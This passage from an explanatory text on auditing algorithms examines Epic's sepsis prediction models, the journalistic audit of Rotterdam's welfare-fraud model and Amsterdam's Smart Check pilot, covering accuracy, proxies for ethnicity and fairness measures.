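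An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the model in clinical settings with different workflows and had published positive effects on patients. At one hospital, mortality among patients with high scores who had not yet received suitable antibiotics fell from 24.3% to 15.9% after staff began using the score as a screening test. Other changes in care over the same period could have contributed to the fall. Nor does the fall show that the alarm is accurate, since even a poor alarm may help if it makes staff look at patients more often. Kamran and colleagues, however, cite a study by Burgin and others in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

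### The revised model

These results no longer apply to hospitals that have updated. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which EHRIntelligence describes as a response to critical evaluations. Epic trained it using the Sepsis-3 definition, which combines suspected infection with organ damage, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. Three evaluations from 2026 cover different versions of this set-up.

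| Evaluation | Hospitals | Encounters | Set-up | AUC per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Four health systems | 227,091 | Tuned locally, alerts live | 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the system |
| Dutta and colleagues | Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | Trained locally, alerts hidden | 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Tufts Medicine | 31,951 | Not tuned, alerts hidden | 0.86 |

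In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions of Epic's sepsis model on the same patients. The new version did better at all four health systems, where the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. This time the independent results agree with Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86. A 2025 evaluation of 35,076 emergency visits also found an AUC of 0.90.

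Much of the criticism about timing no longer applies either. When the researchers counted only scores from before staff ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found no drop in AUC for Sepsis-3 when they stopped counting scores at the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate test.

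The AUC also depends on who is in the sample. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, and most of them were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75. The definition of sepsis matters too, since the hospital's records contained 5,832 cases by Sepsis-3 but only 2,366 by the definition the federal government uses to measure hospital quality.

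Epic advises hospitals to ignore the score during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because early scores are unreliable. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria in that window, and Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded them from the results. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the remaining cases, which at Michigan is about 42% of all sepsis patients.

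The threshold needed to catch those 60% was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia. A threshold chosen at one hospital can therefore fail at another, as happened with the hip-fracture detector.

Staff at the four health systems would still face a heavy load of alerts, 21 to 35 for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) explain how a good AUC can hide this. Evaluators usually take one score per patient, the highest before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the stay. By that method, the AUC was 0.86 and the Tufts hospitals would get six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers instead checked at each hour of a stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts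 for every true one.

Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that hospitals temporarily silence repeat alerts, and estimate that an eight-hour pause would greatly reduce their number. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early in their stay, and the pause can then suppress a later, correct one. The effect may be smaller elsewhere, because the Tufts hospitals had not tuned the model to their patients. A hospital would still need to test its own silencing rule together with the model.

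Sepsis-3 may itself be a poor label for an early warning. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before onset as defined by Sepsis-3. At Tufts, the median warning time was two hours before onset by the same definition. Eight cases are too few to give a reliable average, but a model can warn before the labelled onset and still warn later than clinicians would have started treatment.

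None of the three evaluations measured whether the second version saves lives. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan researchers published their results, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### What a buyer can check

Independent tests of Epic's other models give mixed results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. The model that predicts whether a patient's condition will deteriorate did about as well as Epic had reported, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.80. The first sepsis model and the models for readmission and end-of-life care all fell below Epic's reported ranges, with the end-of-life model at 0.76 against 0.89. The model that predicts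 which patients will miss an appointment also did worse than Epic had reported, at about 0.62 against 0.77. Studies with poor results may be less likely to be published, in which case the true averages are lower.

Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently, with its scores hidden from staff, before using it on patients. This also avoids a problem that affected the four health systems, where the alerts were live. An alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. The model would then have influenced the label that researchers later checked it against.

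| Question | Evidence needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score rank this hospital's patients well? | Scores from a silent run and later outcomes | Hospital |
| Do alerts come before staff act? | The time of each score and each order | Hospital |
| Are people with equal scores equally ill? | Health measures other than the label, by group | Hospital |
| What did the vendor train the model to predict? | The exact definition of the label | Vendor, which may tell customers |
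| Would a different label work better? | The means to retrain the model | Mostly the vendor |
| How does the model perform elsewhere? | Other customers' results | Vendor and other hospitals |

The hospital can answer the first three questions without the vendor's source code if it can export the scores. It can also choose its own threshold and switch the alerts off. It generally cannot find out why the model fails or repair it. Local training helps only in part, since Epic still determined the design and inputs of the model at Mass General Brigham. Outsiders are more limited than customers, because only people at a customer institution can open the documents that describe how Epic developed its models. An independent researcher may therefore not be able to learn what the label is.

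A contract could close some of these gaps. The vendor could agree to disclose the label, the inputs and the training population before the hospital signs, as New South Wales requires in its tenders. The hospital could insist on a silent trial with the right to withdraw, and on a record of every score with its time and model version. It could also insist on notice before each update, since an update can invalidate an earlier test. It would also need permission to publish what it finds. Obermeyer and colleagues could report freely because no agreement restricted them. The contract could also require the vendor to fix a confirmed fault by a set date or release the hospital from payment.

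One hospital has little power to demand all this from the company that runs its records. Epic decides which models can operate inside its system and also sells its own, and Singh argued that its models deserve closer scrutiny for that reason, according to Healthcare Innovation. Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) reported that he also called for more regulatory oversight and for open models that hospitals can easily validate and turn off. Requiring vendors to publish their documentation would get it to hospitals with no bargaining power. It would matter just as much to make hospitals test a model before use, because many install sepsis tools without validating them themselves.

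Small hospitals would struggle to comply with the second rule. A hospital with 1,000 encounters a month, 3% of them involving sepsis, would need to run the alarm silently for about a year to estimate, to within five percentage points, the share of sepsis cases it catches. Collecting the 35,000 encounters that Epic recommends for local training would take nearly three years. Some checks need less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes AEquity, a method that can compare the racial bias of possible labels, including cost and chronic illness, using 1,024 patient records.

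For most other questions, a small hospital would have to rely on results from elsewhere, and these vary widely. When researchers tested the first sepsis model at nine hospitals, its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. If a vendor had to publish results from each site with a description of its patients, a small hospital could look for a site with patients like its own.

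## Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, taken apart by journalists

The journalists who examined Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model obtained the model and the data behind it, but not the records of which people had broken the rules. Hospitals that buy a sepsis alarm have the opposite problem, since they know what happened to their patients but can't inspect the model.

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and re-examines some of them every year. Between 2017 and 2021 the city used a machine learning model, built with the help of the consulting firm Accenture, to choose some of the people to check. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined how the model worked and published the results in March 2023 with the American magazine WIRED and several Dutch partners. Its *Methodology* explains how it carried out the investigation.

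Some checks covered only documents, such as bank statements. In others, investigators visited people's homes and reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead the city to cut a benefit, end it or demand a large repayment.

### Two years of requests

Freedom-of-information laws let the public request government documents, so an auditor can use these laws to examine a public system without an invitation. Lighthouse Reports made more than 100 requests across a dozen countries, according to its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code.

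Rotterdam first released the model's training code, the list of inputs, the city's own performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. This allowed the journalists to carry out only a partial audit, which they described in Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. They could see how the city built the model, but they needed the finished model file to calculate anyone's score. The city agreed to hand over the file in autumn 2022, when it faced possible court action.

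Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent a web page with charts showing how the values of each input were distributed. When the journalists opened the page's source code, they found the individual records used to draw the charts. The city confirmed that this "should not have happened" and asked them to delete the data. The records contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but they described real people. After consulting privacy experts and lawyers, the journalists decided to keep the data until publication, relying on exemptions for journalism in European data protection law.

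Few auditors can count on such a mistake. American agencies often reject similar requests by treating a supplier's software as a trade secret. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers describes requests by the non-profit Electronic Privacy Information Center about a commercial fraud detector. Some agencies never replied. Others released contracts that required the vendor to run validation tests, but refused to release the results. Disclosure was slow even in Rotterdam, which had stopped using the model more than a year before it handed over the model file.

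### 500 small trees

The model is a *gradient boosting machine*, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. Each tree checks a series of facts about a person, such as whether the person is a woman, and each result determines the next check. The path ends in a number that raises or lowers the person's score. The model converts the total into a risk score between 0 and 1. Rotterdam's model has 500 trees with up to nine checks each. The training software builds them in sequence, and each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones.

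A question deep in a decision tree applies only to people who gave certain earlier answers, so the same characteristic can affect two people's scores quite differently. To find the effect of having a child, for example, an auditor has to run the model and measure it, because there is no single weight to look up.

The 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood and the length of a person's last relationship. Others recorded how often someone had emailed the city, whether they played sport, and what caseworkers thought of their appearance.

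The city ranked recipients by score and referred the top tenth for investigation. That would be about 3,000 people a year, but the city typically investigated only 1,000 to 1,500 of those with the highest scores. Because it might not check the same person two years in a row, the journalists assumed that anyone in the top tenth was likely to face an investigation.

### Changing one characteristic at a time

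The journalists used two tests of fairness. *Statistical parity* means that two groups have the same selection rate. For parents and other people, for example, it requires that

P(flagged | parent) = P(flagged | not a parent).

To test this, the journalists scored everyone in the training data and set the threshold so that a tenth of them were above it. They calculated the share of each group above the threshold. If 17% of parents were above it, parents were over-represented by a factor of 1.7. Pymetrics compared selection rates in a similar way when it applied the four-fifths rule.

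This test doesn't show what causes a gap. Parents may also differ from other recipients in age, housing or relationship history, and any of these could raise their scores. The second test, *controlled statistical parity*, therefore measures whether two people who differ in only one characteristic are equally likely to be flagged.

To test the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the entire dataset, one recording everyone as a man and the other recording everyone as a woman, with all other inputs unchanged. They ran both copies through the model and compared each person's two scores. About 90 people in every 1,000 scored above the original threshold in the all-male copy, compared with about 113 in the all-female copy. The model therefore flagged the same people 1.25 times as often when the data described them as women.

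The journalists found more than 130 dependencies between inputs, such as that a person recorded as a parent must have at least one child, so they changed linked inputs together. They also repeated their tests on artificial data that resembled the training data, because a model can behave differently on people it was not trained on.

The controlled test can miss discrimination through proxies. An auditor cannot vary a characteristic that is not an input to the model, such as ethnicity, so she has to think of its proxies and vary those instead. In Rotterdam, language was the strongest proxy for ethnicity that the journalists could identify.

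### Language, age, parenthood and gender

| Characteristic | Real groups compared | Same people, characteristic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch language requirement | The model flagged people who had not passed almost twice as often as those who had | More than 1.5 times as often as if they had passed 720 days earlier |
| Age | Average scores fell as age rose | Average scores ranged from 0.559 to 0.450, depending on age |
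| Parenthood | Parents over-represented by a factor of almost 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09 with one child |
| Gender | Women over-represented, with an average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher as women |

About 20 inputs concerned language. When the journalists changed all the measures of Dutch proficiency together, the model flagged people with poor Dutch 2.22 times as often as people with good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which advises the government, says that selecting people as high-risk based on language is indirect discrimination by origin. But language does not correspond exactly to ethnicity. Turkish speakers, for example, were under-represented among those flagged. The city had codes for 265 languages, but it had recorded many people under the code 0, which officials could not explain. The model flagged these people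 more often than average.

The results for parents show why both tests are useful. Having one child made little difference when nothing else changed, so most of the gap between parents and other people must have come from related inputs, such as relationship history. If the city had removed only parenthood from the model, parents would probably still have faced many more investigations.

The gender result is the least certain. In the artificial data, the model flagged men slightly more often than women overall, although being a woman raised the score when everything else stayed the same. In a pilot of an earlier version, women made up 44% of the high scorers whom the city investigated, compared with 58% of a random group. The age result was more consistent. High scorers in that pilot were 35 years old on average, compared with 47 in the random group.

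### A migrant mother and a single Dutch man

The journalists also combined characteristics into profiles, because the trees can give a combination more weight than its parts would suggest. They based the profiles on the results for single inputs and on interviews with more than a dozen people who had been investigated.

One profile was a mother of two with money problems who had been in a long relationship. The model flagged people with her characteristics almost three times as often as men with the opposite ones. Another profile was an Arabic-speaking man with poor Dutch who shared a home with three others in Delfshaven, a district where nearly 70% of residents have a migrant background. When the journalists gave everyone in the dataset his characteristics, more than 16% scored above the threshold, compared with the usual 10%.

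They then combined the two profiles. When they made everyone a migrant mother, more than 26% scored above the threshold, over five times the share when they made everyone a single Dutch man. The threshold in these tests was probably too high, because people in the training data tended to score higher than Rotterdam's welfare recipients as a whole. At the journalists' estimate of the real threshold, the model would have flagged nearly half of the migrant mothers.

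These figures show how far several disadvantages can add up. The journalists deliberately chose characteristics that raised the score, so the figures don't measure how often the model flagged an average migrant mother.

### From the city's files to a suspicion

Many of the problems began before anyone trained the model. Although the project was about fraud, its training label also covered mistakes, so a person who misunderstood a form could get the same label as someone who hid a job. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the municipality's draft report on earlier versions of the model, counts a case as a violation if the city reclaimed money or ended or adjusted the benefit. The project team had decided against using deliberate fraud as the label because it could not always determine intent from the records.

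The model was trained on people the city had already investigated. About half of them were labelled as having a violation, compared with about 21% in a random sample. The way the city had chosen these people was a greater danger to the ranking than the excess of violations, which can raise everyone's score without changing their order. The city had investigated some people at random, others after anonymous tips, and others in campaigns that targeted a group, such as young men in one neighbourhood.

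Suppose men and women break the rules equally often, but the city selects the women it investigates mostly from tips and the men mostly through a campaign. If it finds violations in half of the tip cases and a fifth of the campaign cases, a model trained on these cases will learn that women are riskier. The journalists did not know which groups this had affected in Rotterdam, but the way the city selected cases made some distortion very likely.

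The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. This shortage mattered because age was by far the model's most important input.

The caseworkers' notes were another weak point. A caseworker might record low self-esteem because someone needed help, and the model could then use the note to predict a violation. Gemeente Rotterdam found that nearly all the most important inputs in the pilot version described the city's dealings with a person, such as appointments and earlier investigations. The project team took this as a sign that the model was combining knowledge scattered across the city's files. But the model may also have learned whom officials were already watching. Everyone in the pilot's high-scoring group had already been the subject of an investigation or at least a report, compared with 31% of the random group.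 The team warned that the model could reinforce itself by repeatedly putting the same people under suspicion.

The team caught one serious fault early. Its first dataset used the city's records from after each investigation, and one version of the model learned that people living in Breda or Suriname often broke the rules. Officials had most probably entered those addresses only after an investigation uncovered them. This kind of leakage also made Epic's first sepsis model look better than it was. The team fixed its dataset by reconstructing what the city had known just before each investigation began.

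Rotterdam was less thorough about bias. Its code included a script to check whether the highest scorers included too many people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status. The handbook for data scientists did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

### Better than chance, but not by much

The 2017 pilot was sensibly designed. Investigators checked 151 people from the thousand highest scorers and 101 chosen at random, without knowing which group each person was in.

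| Result | High scorers | Random group |
|---|---|---|
| City ended the benefit | 22.5% | 8.9% |
| City reclaimed money | 23.8% | 24.8% |
| Either or both | 40.4% | 30.7% |

The team concluded that the model worked, but a model no better than a random draw would have produced a difference as large as the one in the last row about 13% of the time. The difference in ended benefits was much less likely to arise by chance. Even that result may be partly misleading, because the team noticed that high scorers were more likely to leave welfare for work or study before anyone investigated them (8% compared with 3%). The model may have been identifying people whose circumstances were about to change, some of whom would soon have stopped claiming anyway.

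The city's evaluation found that the later version, which the journalists tested, was 50% more accurate than random selection. If random checks find violations in 21 of 100 people, the model would find them in about 32 of 100, and the other 68 would be investigated needlessly. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell examined the curve of the model's error rates at every threshold and called the model "essentially random guessing". Both descriptions can be true, because a model can rank most people poorly and still find somewhat more violations than chance among the people it ranks highest.

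### What the journalists could not test

The journalists did not have each person's label, so they could not compare error rates between groups, as Amsterdam later did with its own model. They could show that the model flagged people with poor Dutch more often, but not whether those people had broken the rules more often. A model meant to find people at higher risk will score some groups higher, so unequal selection rates alone do not prove that the model is wrong about those groups.

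The labels alone would not have allowed a fair comparison, because they depended on whom the city had investigated and how, as in the two districts of the invented benefits office. A fair comparison would require people the city had chosen at random to investigate. The training data included some, but the journalists could not tell which ones they were.

The controlled test also produced some unlikely profiles, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The training data probably included few such cases, so the model's scores for them are a poor guide to how it would score people in practice. The artificial data mostly gave similar results, but it came from a statistical copy of the same unrepresentative records, so it could not correct their gaps.

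The city retrained the model every year, but the journalists tested only the version from 2020 and 2021. About 70% of its inputs were also in the first version. The results are therefore good evidence about the final version but weaker evidence about the earlier ones, as the difference in the gender results suggests.

### The city's own auditors

The Rotterdam Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam) criticised the model in 2021, two years before the journalists published their tests. Its report, *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), warned that the model could produce biased results, for example by using low literacy as a proxy, and that the city had not done enough to prevent this. The auditors could not trace how officials had made ethical choices about the model, and people called for a re-examination had no way to understand what part it had played. The auditors also found that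 the city had no central person responsible for algorithms and no guidelines for evaluating them. The city accepted all six of the report's recommendations.

In a letter that April, the Dutch trade union FNV (2021) pointed out that the auditors had found no documentation of how the algorithm worked. The 2018 project report describes an earlier version at length, so the city had once written much of this down, but the auditors apparently didn't receive that report.

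The city suspended the model in mid-2021. It told the journalists that its own assessments had found bias, which it could not remove despite changing the inputs four times. The journalists' audit therefore cannot have caused the suspension. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) incorrectly states in its summary that Rotterdam discontinued the model in 2023 after the investigation, though a table in the same chapter gives 2021 as the model's last year.

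The journalists measured what the Court of Audit had only warned about. The city accepted their overall findings and agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, although it noted that some people born in the Netherlands also have low literacy. It was developing a replacement but declined to share details.

The city had paused work on the replacement by the end of June 2023, as it confirmed in *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), a reply to a city councillor's questions. By then the national data protection authority had also asked for information about the algorithm, so it is hard to say how much the journalists' investigation contributed to the decision.

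In its reply, the city also disputed that the model had treated anyone as a fraudster. It described a re-examination as a routine interview that follows the same procedure however people are selected. It said these interviews mostly uncover mistakes, which are better for the recipient if corrected early, and that fraud investigations are separate and begin with a specific tip or report. This is a fair point about the label, which did not distinguish fraud from error. But the city had called the project "analytics welfare fraud" and ended the benefits of more than a fifth of the high scorers in the pilot, so someone who has to defend their income may see little difference between the two procedures.

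### Which characteristics a city may use

The journalists' tests could measure how much each input mattered but could not determine whether the city should have used it. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) addressed that question for the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*. Their advisory committee, which the city had not commissioned, concluded that profiling for re-examinations can be acceptable under strict conditions.

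The committee accepted missed appointments, reminders to send in information and the type of household as criteria. It rejected gender, neighbourhood, low literacy, number of children, visits to a psychologist and caseworkers' views on how assertive or professional someone seemed. It also accepted age, although the journalists had presented young people's higher scores as a form of bias. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the criterion is judged separately from the model. A city might have a good reason to check younger people more often, but it could hardly learn that reason from data on 52 young people.

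El Aazani and colleagues also argue that whether it is fair to select someone depends on what happens to them afterward. If re-examinations were meant to help people correct their paperwork, a city would have more freedom to select those who need assistance. By that reasoning, limited Dutch language skills might justify offering someone an interpreter but not searching their home.

The committee wanted cities to combine profiling with random checks, so that they also check people the model would overlook. It considered Rotterdam's type of model too complex to explain to the people it selects. The journalists' work supports this view. They needed a specialist team, the model file and thousands of altered records to explain much of the model's behaviour, and a welfare recipient has none of these.

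Van Schie and colleagues argue that the city could have recognised the bias before using the model. They compare the categories among the inputs with the history of Dutch welfare policy, which has long treated single mothers and migrant families with suspicion. For this they needed only the list of inputs, which a city alderman had included in a public letter in 2021. An auditor could do the same at the design stage, when removing an input takes little work.

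An auditor can use a list of inputs to decide what to test, but has to run the model to learn how those inputs affect the score. When the journalists tested the Rotterdam model, whether a person was single had little effect on the score, though including that input might seem an obvious way to penalise single mothers. The length of the person's current or last relationship mattered more.

The Court of Audit returned to the subject in 2024 at the council's request. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2* reports that the court's second verdict was milder, but that the auditors found more than 60 algorithms that might carry risks. The city's public register listed 20 at the time, eight of them as high-risk. The auditors called internal oversight weak. They objected mainly that officials were still making ethical choices about algorithms that the auditors believed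 elected politicians should make. The council pressed the responsible alderman for a plan.

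## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam made bias tests a central part of its welfare model, Smart Check, whereas Rotterdam's staff never ran the one they had written. Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, piloted it on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it that November. Lighthouse Reports investigated the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

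Smart Check screened new applications for welfare, whereas Rotterdam's model ranked people already receiving it. In Amsterdam, a caseworker normally reads each application and decides whether to send it to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing (Pulitzer Center, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find wrongdoing in a larger share of cases. It also wanted to keep applicants out of debt, since people who are overpaid have to pay back the excess (Trouw, *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer*, 2025). Officials projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

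### The design

Smart Check is an *explainable boosting machine*, a model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. A data scientist can plot how an input such as assets raises or lowers an applicant's score, which was impossible with Rotterdam's 500 trees. The model had 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. They knew this might not be enough, and City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a manual for the city's own developers, warns that less obvious proxies can remain.

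The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. An employee then completed a six-question checklist, which included whether the three data points that most affected the score clearly indicated an irregularity. Staff could send the application to an enforcement specialist or back for ordinary processing, and a different employee made the final decision.

The data was the weakest part of the design. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of all beneficiaries. The city also admitted that its staff had assigned the label partly by subjective judgement.

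### A trial without consequences

The city first ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Specialists re-examined the ones it flagged, and their verdicts did not affect the applicants.

In the May 2022 results, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

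The city then tested its caseworkers for bias too, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had erred in the opposite direction from the model, wrongly selecting women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others. The model's bias therefore cannot be explained simply as a copy of the caseworkers' prejudices. However, the model had learned from investigations of people already on welfare, whom the city may have selected differently from the way caseworkers screened new applicants.

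### Four ways to count wrong flags

"Wrongly flagged more often" can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the first model.

| Measure | What it divides | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Flagged people, by everyone in the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, by everyone in the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, by those who did not merit investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% |
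| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, by all flagged people | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures. Dutch applicants did worse on the false discovery rate (100% minus the precision), meaning that a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The city chose to equalise the *false positive share* because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigation. It argued that the false discovery rate reflects how efficiently the model predicts more than how it affects vulnerable groups. The share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because a city only has to check the people it flagged and doesn't need to know how many of the others had applied correctly.

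One identity links all four measures to the base rate, here the share of a group that merits investigation:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate) = false discovery rate × selection rate

The published figures imply each group's base rate, the share of applicants who merited investigation. For non-Dutch applicants, 17.68 ÷ 43.88 is 0.403, so about 40% did not merit investigation and the base rate is about 60%. For Dutch applicants, 13.70 ÷ 25.86 is 0.530, so the base rate is about 47%. Lighthouse Reports does not state which cases the figures cover. The false positive shares (17.68% and 13.70%) differ by 29%, close to the 30% from the trial, but base rates this high look more like those in the training data.

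When base rates differ between groups, a model that produces any false positives cannot equalize both the false positive share and the false positive rate. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to the Dutch level of 13.70%, it would have succeeded by its own definition. But the model would still have flagged for a check 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. The choice of measure matters much less when few people merit investigation. With base rates of 10% and 7%, equal shares would leave the false positive rates only about 3% apart.

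The identity also implies that groups with different base rates cannot have equal false positive rates above zero, equal false discovery rates and equal selection rates. If their false positive rates are equal, their false positive shares must differ. Each share is the false discovery rate multiplied by the selection rate, so at least one of those rates must differ too.

Lighthouse Reports goes further and compares the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. The identity does not imply this. Suppose a better model flagged 40% of each group and was wrong about a third of the people it flagged in each. Every gap in the table would shrink. The selection rates, false discovery rates and false positive shares would be equal across the groups, and the false positive rates would be 33% and 25%, a gap of 8 points compared with the first model's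 18.

To achieve this, the city would have needed a model that ranked Dutch applicants more accurately. Amsterdam adjusted its existing model, and such adjustments often trade one gap for another. Lighthouse Reports sometimes writes "false positive rate" where it appears to mean the share, so it is not always clear which measure its later results use.

### Reweighting the training data

The team corrected the model by *reweighting*, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Suppose a city has 100 past cases, 50 from each of two groups, and investigators found a problem in 20 Western cases and 30 non-Western ones. In a common version of the method, Western cases with a problem and non-Western cases without one each count as 1.25, while all other cases count as 0.83. After weighting, each group has the equivalent of 25 cases with a problem and 25 without, so the model is less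 likely to treat inputs associated with a non-Western nationality as signs of risk.

After Amsterdam changed the weights in these directions, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share on the trial data. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The team had corrected only for nationality, and men remained at a disadvantage. Lighthouse Reports found that even before reweighting, the model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that reweighting widened this gap. The city had not looked at parenthood. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially. One would expect this if the model dropped its least certain flags against non-Dutch people and added less certain flags against Dutch people.

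Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, wrote to officials that reweighting could equalise the totals for migrants while the model still treated migrant women unfairly. The model might treat migrant women in certain neighbourhoods even worse, he wrote, and this would be hard to notice.

### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%), according to Çapkurt's *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (2025). The application form disclosed the use of the algorithm and let people opt out, but nobody did.

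| Stage | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It also failed in its main purpose of reducing the number of investigations, which rose. Lighthouse Reports found that flagged applications were hardly more likely to merit investigation than those caseworkers had picked.

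The city judged this last point differently. Çapkurt, a Leiden law lecturer and vice-chair of Amsterdam's personal data commission, cites a January 2024 letter in which the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, told the city council that the model had selected cases more effectively than the manual process. The two accounts may use different measures of success. A model that flags more people at the same precision finds more faulty applications in total, but it also wrongly flags more people. The comparison is also weak because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could compare it only with the caseworkers' earlier results.

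Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and some colleagues wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Groot Wassink ended the project in late November 2023. He later said he would have struggled to defend a biased algorithm to the city council: "There would have been parties who would have rightly criticized me." The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

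The reason Groot Wassink gave in his letter was that the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever do so, and that the real question is how much bias is acceptable. The city's audit office had raised a similar point weeks before the project ended. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the executive accepted the office's advice to discuss with the council how certain the city should be that an algorithm is free of bias. Officials had run the pilot before that discussion, so they had no agreed limit for judging a gap of 22%.

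### Possible causes of the reversal

The excess of flags is easier to explain. Suppose half the training cases merited investigation but only 10% of real applications do. If nothing else differed, an application that scored 0.56 would have only about a 12% chance of meriting investigation. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have produced fewer flags but would not necessarily have removed the gaps between groups.

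The reweighting may have overcorrected. It made the model more likely to flag people with a Western nationality, and a correction that balanced the 2021 and 2022 applications could have been too strong for those from 2023. But the city had not reweighted by sex, so overcorrection would explain the reversal between men and women only if sex and nationality were linked through the model's inputs.

The change may also come from how staff judged the flagged applications. A flag counts as wrong when a staff member decides that the application did not merit investigation, and the city knew that these decisions were partly subjective. The pilot also had the same pattern as the caseworkers' own screening. If staff cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily than others, regardless of who or what had flagged them, both the caseworkers and the model would seem biased against those groups. However,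 the trial on past applications had the opposite pattern, so this explanation works only if the specialists in that trial judged cases differently.

Chance could also have contributed. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the applicants were women, a model that treated the sexes alike would still produce a gap of at least 22%, in either direction, about one time in eight.

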